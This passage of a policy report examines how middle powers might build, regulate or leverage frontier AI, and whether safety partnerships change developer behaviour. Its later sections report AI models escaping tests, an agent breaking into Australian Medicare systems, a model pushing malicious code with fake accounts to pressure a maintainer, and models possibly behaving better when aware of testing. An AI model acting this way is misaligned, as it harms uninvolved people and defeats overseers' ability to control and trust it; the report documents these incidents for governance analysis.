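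The *Blueprint*, whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, argues for something much larger, a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent and resources that cannot each sustain frontier development alone. Its economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. A summary of the proposal, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training a model and then each pay for their own use of it.

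Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. Ten countries splitting that bill equally would pay $660 million each. The researchers assume that costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, and they leave out staff pay. They also project that the price of the leading cluster of chips will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. These figures cover one run and one cluster, but a leading developer may need several of each in a year.

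Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, instead estimated that everything a new frontier developer would need would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying teams and technology from existing AI companies | $25 billion |
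| Computing power to use until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht says his computing figures could be well off, but thinks they are roughly the right size. Even if the true total is only half his estimate, EFAI's initial funding is about 200 times too small to compete at the frontier. The *Blueprint* suggests that better research methods and a narrower focus could let a partnership spend less than the Americans. This is possible, since DeepSeek and Mistral got fairly close to the frontier cheaply, but a company with far more chips can copy a good method and use it on a larger scale.

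The infrastructure is also running late. The *Blueprint*, published in November 2025, relied on Europe having five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with over 100,000 AI chips. The Commission opened bidding only on 30 July 2026, offering €10 billion for seven, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). It hopes private investors will add another €20 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was firmly committed at the time.

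### Who would run it, and could they keep it secure?

Abecassis and colleagues propose a few central sites, to which members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it without seeking every member's consent. The proposal leaves members to decide whether to license finished models, release them openly or let a central body run them. This could be the hardest question to settle, because one government might want the model for its armed forces while another refused to allow military use. An open release would settle that dispute, but it would make the model available to everyone, including both countries' enemies.

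The project would probably need American chips, so Washington could obstruct it without acting against the laboratory itself. If the partnership rented computing power abroad, the provider might also copy its methods, tamper with its models or cut it off. Spreading the work across several countries would reduce reliance on any one site, but thieves could steal the finished model by finding a weakness at any of the sites that held it.

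Recruitment may be easier than these problems suggest. The *Blueprint* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left years ago, such as a French researcher at a company in California, though many might return for interesting work and enough money. Citations are also a poor guide to whether someone can manage a training run on 100,000 chips.

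Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join because they depend on the United States for security. Members might also leave, since Washington could offer them data centres and an exemption from export controls for doing so. He proposes making members hand over most of their contribution early, with no way to take it back. A finance minister would find that hard to defend, particularly when the first model might arrive two years later and still be worse than an American one.

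Leicht argues that a cheaper version is not worth building. If the United States withholds its best models, he reasons, a model several months behind them will not protect a country, and if the United States does not withhold them, the country would do better to buy them. He overlooks short interruptions like the one in June. A slightly older model could have kept a hospital's software running for those 18 days, even if it could not have matched Mythos at finding security flaws. But open-weight models already provide some of that protection at far lower cost, so a joint laboratory would have to offer something they don't, such as support that a government could rely on for ten years.

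### Would a joint laboratory add another racer?

People call very different plans a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed making one laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggested merging existing frontier projects into one secure and transparent project. Both plans would reduce the number of competitors, but neither could work without American and probably Chinese consent.

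A middle-power laboratory would add another AI developer. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version would be two or three generations behind the leaders and do little for safety. It argues that the main obstacles to safe AI are weak enforcement and a lack of political will, which more research won't remove. It proposes that governments instead agree on binding limits and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not secretly making nuclear weapons.

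The objection about racing is weaker if the laboratory does stay that far behind. The laboratory would waste money, but the American companies would have little reason to speed up. A successful laboratory is more worrying, because it could make them speed up, and the governments that had spent hundreds of billions on it would be under pressure to release models before finishing their safety work.

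Supporters reply that owning a frontier model would give middle powers a place in negotiations about limits. It might, but a country can also be heard by offering something the negotiators need, such as trusted inspectors. Members could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance that outside evaluators could stop a release and that the project would accept any limits its American and Chinese rivals accepted. A public laboratory devoted to safety research would avoid most of the danger and cost much less, but its members would still depend on foreign suppliers.

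### Lithography, memory and materials

Several middle powers already hold positions in the supply chain that American companies cannot easily replace.

| Position | Who depends on it | How quickly withholding would hurt | Cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch extreme ultraviolet machines | The makers of advanced chips in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Slowly for new machines; faster if ASML also stopped repairs and spare parts | ASML would lose its main customers |
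| South Korean high-bandwidth memory | Nvidia and other designers of AI chips | Within months, since every new chip needs it | Samsung and SK Hynix would lose sales to Micron, their American rival |
| Japanese light-sensitive chemicals and other materials | Chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Quickly, once factories had used up their stocks | Customers would pay other suppliers to replace Japanese ones |

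The Netherlands' leverage looks the strongest because ASML has no competitor, but it would be awkward to use against the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mainly in Taiwan, so an effective ban on selling new ASML machines would have to hit a Taiwanese company first. The ban would also take years to have its full effect, since TSMC could keep using the machines it has. ASML also depends on other countries, since it makes its light sources in California and gets its mirrors from Germany.

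Withholding memory chips would have a faster effect. If South Korea stopped exporting them, Nvidia could probably not finish as many AI chips that year. But chips are South Korea's largest export and American troops help to defend the country, so its government would be risking its economy and its security. Customers also respond by looking for other suppliers, as Japan's 2019 dispute with South Korea showed, so the threat may work only once.

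Leicht suggests a more limited use, which he calls a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to a joint laboratory, the coalition would stop supplying machines, memory and materials. It would ask only for sales to continue. The plan makes sense because Nvidia, an influential American company that wants to keep both its supplies and its customers, would have a reason to lobby Washington for the same thing. But the coalition would need a way to compensate companies such as ASML for lost sales, or the country with the most useful product would bear most of the cost.

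Governments could also use these positions to strike deals instead of threatening to withhold supplies. Chatham House recommends offering AI companies specialised products in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. The Dutch government might, for instance, support faster deliveries of machines to American factories if Washington promised six months' notice before restricting Dutch users. Washington could still break that promise in a crisis, but it would risk losing the faster deliveries. Britain has less to trade. Its best-known chip company, Arm, designs processors used around the world, but Japan's SoftBank owns most of it.

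### The EU's power over its market

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties directly on companies that develop general-purpose models, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, including evaluating the models, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

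*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 jurisdictions that matter to AI governance but have no frontier developer. It finds that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and that only 22 per cent of the provisions studied were in binding law. Most existing duties fall on companies that use or distribute AI, and almost none of the bodies that test models can act on what they find.

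The incidents of summer 2026 may provide the first serious test of the Act. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations, including whether any of the victims were in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month, though the decision might slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

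The companies have a plausible defence, since the Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

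If the Commission's reading holds, a company that wants to sell a model in the EU will have to answer to the Commission for how it tests that model in the United States. The EU's power over sales would then give it some power over development. If the companies win, the EU will still be able to regulate the models they sell there but may have little say over what happens before release.

### What a developer stands to lose

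In an illustrative case, a developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide, including $6 billion from a coalition of middle powers. After the costs of serving the coalition's customers, it keeps $3 billion of that $6 billion. Complying with the coalition's rules would cost $400 million a year, and the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion.

| Developer's choice | Expected yearly gain from the coalition's market |
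|---|---|
| Comply | $3bn − $0.4bn = $2.6bn |
| Leave the market | $0 |
| Stay and break the rules, with a 25% chance of the maximum fine | $3bn − (0.25 × $1.2bn) = $2.7bn |
| Stay and break the rules, with a 25% chance of the fine and a one-year ban | $3bn − 0.25 × ($1.2bn + $3bn) = $1.95bn |

With fines alone, the developer does slightly better by breaking the rules. Complying becomes the better choice only if the chance of a fine exceeds 33 per cent ($0.4bn ÷ $1.2bn). If the coalition can also ban the model for a year, that threshold falls to about 10 per cent ($0.4bn ÷ $4.2bn). The threat of a ban therefore deters the developer much more than the fine does, provided the developer believes governments would impose a ban despite the harm to their own citizens.

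The $3 billion limits what the coalition can demand. If a rule cost the developer $4 billion a year, perhaps because it delayed every new model worldwide, leaving would be cheaper than complying. Adding countries where the developer earned another $2 billion would raise the limit to $4 billion. This is a good argument for Britain and the EU to accept the same test reports, since a developer could then pay for one set of tests and sell in both markets. A country where the developer kept only $50 million a year could not make it accept a rule that cost more than that.

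Even a large market may not change how a developer behaves elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of the EU's influence. On one view, its rules have little effect abroad because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market would be too expensive. Both views can be right about different rules. A company can write a risk report for one market alone, but if it trains a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, it has little reason to remove that training for customers outside Europe.

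The calculation also leaves out the American government. If Washington threatened tariffs that mattered more to the EU than any safety rule, the Commission might impose a small fine or none, and developers would take that into account. For this reason, Leicht thinks enforcement against frontier companies is politically fragile. The two possible investigations will give other governments some idea of whether he is right.

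### The case for concentrating on deployment

Some analysts think middle powers should worry less about who builds AI and more about using it well. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), from the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that middle powers can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) applies the argument to Britain and Canada. It says a model close to the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping if people integrate it properly into their work.

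The economic case is strong. A hospital that uses a decent model to schedule scans and check test results may gain far more than one with a brilliant model that its staff can't connect to patient records. The money is also within reach. Leicht's $500 billion could train a great many nurses and civil servants to use AI, and the benefits would not depend on overtaking companies that started much earlier.

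But the more a country relies on imported AI, the more it has to lose if its access is cut off. The Foundation for American Innovation recognises this and asks what contracts and technical arrangements could guarantee access. Contracts alone could not guarantee it, because an order like the one in June would override them. Governments can limit the damage by keeping a second supplier ready and an open-weight model on their own machines for essential services. They should count these backups as part of the cost of adopting AI.

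Better deployment also doesn't address dangers that arise before a model has any users. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht accepts that the United States could come to control frontier models so tightly that only owning one would protect a country. He still expects governments to choose access deals and American investment, because almost none would spend what it costs to have their own frontier model.

Middle powers that concentrate on deployment can still influence developers. As more British and European companies pay for AI, developers earn more from those markets and have a stronger reason to accept British and European rules. But those companies also become harder to protect if a developer leaves. Governments that want to use their markets as leverage should therefore require providers of essential services to be able to switch models before they come to depend on one.

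## What evidence shows that these partnerships change behaviour?

The clearest evidence comes from government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they fixed weaknesses that British and American testers found in their products or safeguards. There is less evidence that other forms of cooperation change behaviour. Most signatories of the Seoul commitments published safety frameworks, but the leading companies have since loosened some of their promises. G7 members largely kept the two AI promises that researchers checked most recently, but neither was about safety. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australian government systems in June 2026, the company took 84 days to tell the government, and did so by emailing a public inbox.

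Partnerships produce declarations, meetings and test reports, but their effects are changes in behaviour, such as a repaired model, a delayed release or a new law. A partnership can only be credited with such a change if it would not have happened anyway. That is hard to establish because nobody can observe what governments and companies would have done without, for example, the 2024 Seoul summit.

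| Form of cooperation | Outputs | Clearest known effect | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of companies' models | Evaluations and private reports to developers | OpenAI and Anthropic repaired weaknesses | Probably not as quickly |
| Seoul commitments | Safety frameworks from 12 companies | Nine companies wrote their first framework | Unclear |
| Institute network | Three joint exercises and a guide | None found on a model or a release | Not applicable |
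| Agreements between two governments | Memoranda and statements | Canada and Australia joined AISI's research fund | Possibly |
| G7 | Declarations and the Hiroshima code | Some developers publish reports through the OECD | Probably not in a common format |

The network's exercises could hardly have changed a release, because every model it named was already public.

### Weaknesses that government testers found

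In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with AISI and AISI's American counterpart. The American testers found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. Anthropic said that one finding from the government teams led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just blocking a single attack method.

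These cases are persuasive because the link between cause and effect is direct. A tester reported a fault, and the company repaired it. Private testers might have found some of the same faults later, but criminals might have found them too.

However, the companies wrote these accounts and chose which cases to include. If a developer ignored one of AISI's warnings, the public would probably never know. The accounts therefore show that government testing sometimes works, but not how often. AISI could publish how many serious weaknesses it reported each year and how many of them developers fixed, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

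No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because AISI objected. In September 2026, developers seemed to be cooperating less with the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had again declined to submit a model and that OpenAI might also withhold one.

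AISI may have missed some models in September partly because it had paused some of its own testing. In July, models in its cybersecurity tests acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

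Newer models behaved better when investigators looked into the incident, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as better training and the models' awareness of being tested. The disagreement matters for every claim that a developer has fixed a model's behaviour, because if models behave better when they know they are being tested, one could pass the repeat test and still misbehave in ordinary use.

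### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

The companies that signed in Seoul each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which is the easiest of their promises to check. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* names only six, but it omits Samsung, which also signed and was not among the 12.

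That study, by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover, for example, whether a company states the greatest risk it will accept. Firm promises scored better than phrases like "may consider". The median score was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

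SaferAI scored companies on their documents, so a careful company would score badly if it published little. A company could also score well despite breaking detailed promises. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests, although it had committed to share evaluation results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also assesses conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They had public documents, and survey answers for five of the companies, but could not verify what the companies told them. The table covers the seven companies in the index that signed the Seoul commitments, with earlier grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

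| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index grade for framework, December 2025 | Index grade for framework, July 2026 | Status of framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | Published, mostly implemented |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | Published, partly implemented |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | Published, mostly implemented |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | Published, partly implemented |
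| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | Published, partly implemented |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No framework | D- | D- | Not published |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F | Not published |

The description "mostly implemented" comes partly from the companies themselves. Small changes in grade also mean little, because the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators between editions. For example, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because of a 0.03-point drop on a scale that runs to 4.3.

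The bigger change in 2026 is in what the companies promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their limits. In February, for instance, Anthropic turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. These changes are hard to reconcile with the companies' Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, argues that a company should be honest about its constraints instead of keeping commitments it won't follow in practice. This argument is reasonable, but it also suggests that the original promise would have failed just when it was needed.

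*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions to measure how common such changes are. Of the changes that mattered, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' summaries clearly identified 36 per cent of these changes, mentioned 34 per cent only vaguely and left out 30 per cent. Weakened commitments were less likely to be clearly identified than strengthened ones. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human coder, so the exact figures are uncertain. The count also gives minor commitments the same weight as vital ones.

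### How much credit does Seoul deserve?

Three of the 12 companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Anthropic published its first in September 2023, eight months before the summit. The summit could therefore have prompted at most nine of the companies to adopt frameworks, and those nine do not include the two with the highest SaferAI scores.

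Signing the commitments also does not reliably distinguish the companies that published a framework from those that didn't. Mistral and Zhipu signed but have no framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek have none either, but they never signed, which fits the idea that the commitments made a difference.

Companies may also keep promises because the promises already suit the way they work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined earlier promises that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024, and found that the first companies to sign generally kept their promises better than later ones. The researchers suspect this was true of the early signatories. If so, a high score partly reflects which companies chose to sign, and the same may be true of the Seoul promises.

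The frameworks have had some effects. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it applied stricter safeguards to some of its models in May 2025 under its own framework. It also says that voluntary frameworks helped shape laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but GovAI agrees. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached, which suggests that the threat of enforcement prompted improvements that the Seoul promises had not.

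The most plausible argument that the Seoul summit changed behaviour is that it helped spread safety frameworks from three companies to twelve, which made it easier for legislators to demand them from the rest. This is difficult to prove, because California might have copied Anthropic's framework without any summit.

### How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

Governments could not have learned about the OpenAI incident promptly, because OpenAI itself was slow to understand it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face was enough, without any agreement between governments, to make Anthropic look for the same problem in about 141,000 records of its own tests, where it found three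 incidents and then a fourth.

Australia's is the best-documented case of a government receiving a warning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives most of the dates, drawing on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
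|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gets into a Medicare statistics site | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old tests | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
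| 24 September | The break-in becomes public | 98 |

The OpenAI agent reached four government systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials did not believe it had accessed any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

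OpenAI knew about the break-in for nearly four weeks before it sent the email. It says it wanted to finish investigating first and accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, says Sam Altman did not mention the incident when they met earlier in September. Services Australia was also slow, taking another 12 days to ask OpenAI for details.

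Australia belongs to Five Eyes and the institute network, and it had signed its memorandum with Britain a month before the break-in. The published timeline records no warning through any of these partnerships. It is more likely that none of Australia's partners knew than that one warned it secretly, since a secret warning would have given Albanese less reason to complain about the delay. Governments can share only what one of them has found out, and OpenAI had said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

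New laws with reporting deadlines would help less than they appear to. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The Medicare break-in hurt nobody, so the deadline might not have applied unless the incident fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. Even if it had applied, the developer would have reported to authorities in California, who would still have had to tell Australia. The institute network could give developers one emergency contact in each member country, so that the next warning does not go to an inbox that staff check once a day.

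AISI disclosed its own incident much faster than OpenAI did. It identified the problem in July, and Muncaster (2026) had reported on it by 5 August in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because AISI was investigating recent tests rather than records from months earlier. But AISI published its account before it had finished working out why the models behaved as they did, and OpenAI could have done the same.

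### Do G7 members keep their AI promises?

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored governments on their summit promises every year since 1996. Its volunteers search public records for relevant action and give each member +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for failing or doing the opposite. They average the scores and convert them to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 and +1 becomes 100.

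van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, cover 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in 2025. Two were about AI: to sustain programmes that help small businesses adopt it, and to use it in energy systems and supply chains. On each, six of the eight members (the EU counts as one) got +1 and two got 0. The average is 0.75, or 88 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for all 20 promises. Britain scored 90 per cent overall but did slightly worse on AI, with full marks for small businesses and half marks for energy.

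These scores cannot show that the G7 changed anything. A government that already had a programme for small businesses could keep a promise to "sustain" it by carrying on as before. The lowest score, 31 per cent, was for a promise that required members to produce something new together, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals.

The sample is also small. In *G7 France*, a book published for the Evian summit, Scott counts 70 promises on technology in 2025, just over 67 per cent of them on AI. The researchers scored two of these AI promises, out of about 47.

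Neither of those two concerned the safety of frontier models, and there was little on that subject to score. Shamir and Khullar (2025) noted in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that G7 leaders meeting in Canada barely discussed the governance of leading models. Companies' use of the G7's Hiroshima code is easier to check. By June 2026, Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, had not filed a report on how they follow it, according to the Future of Life Institute.
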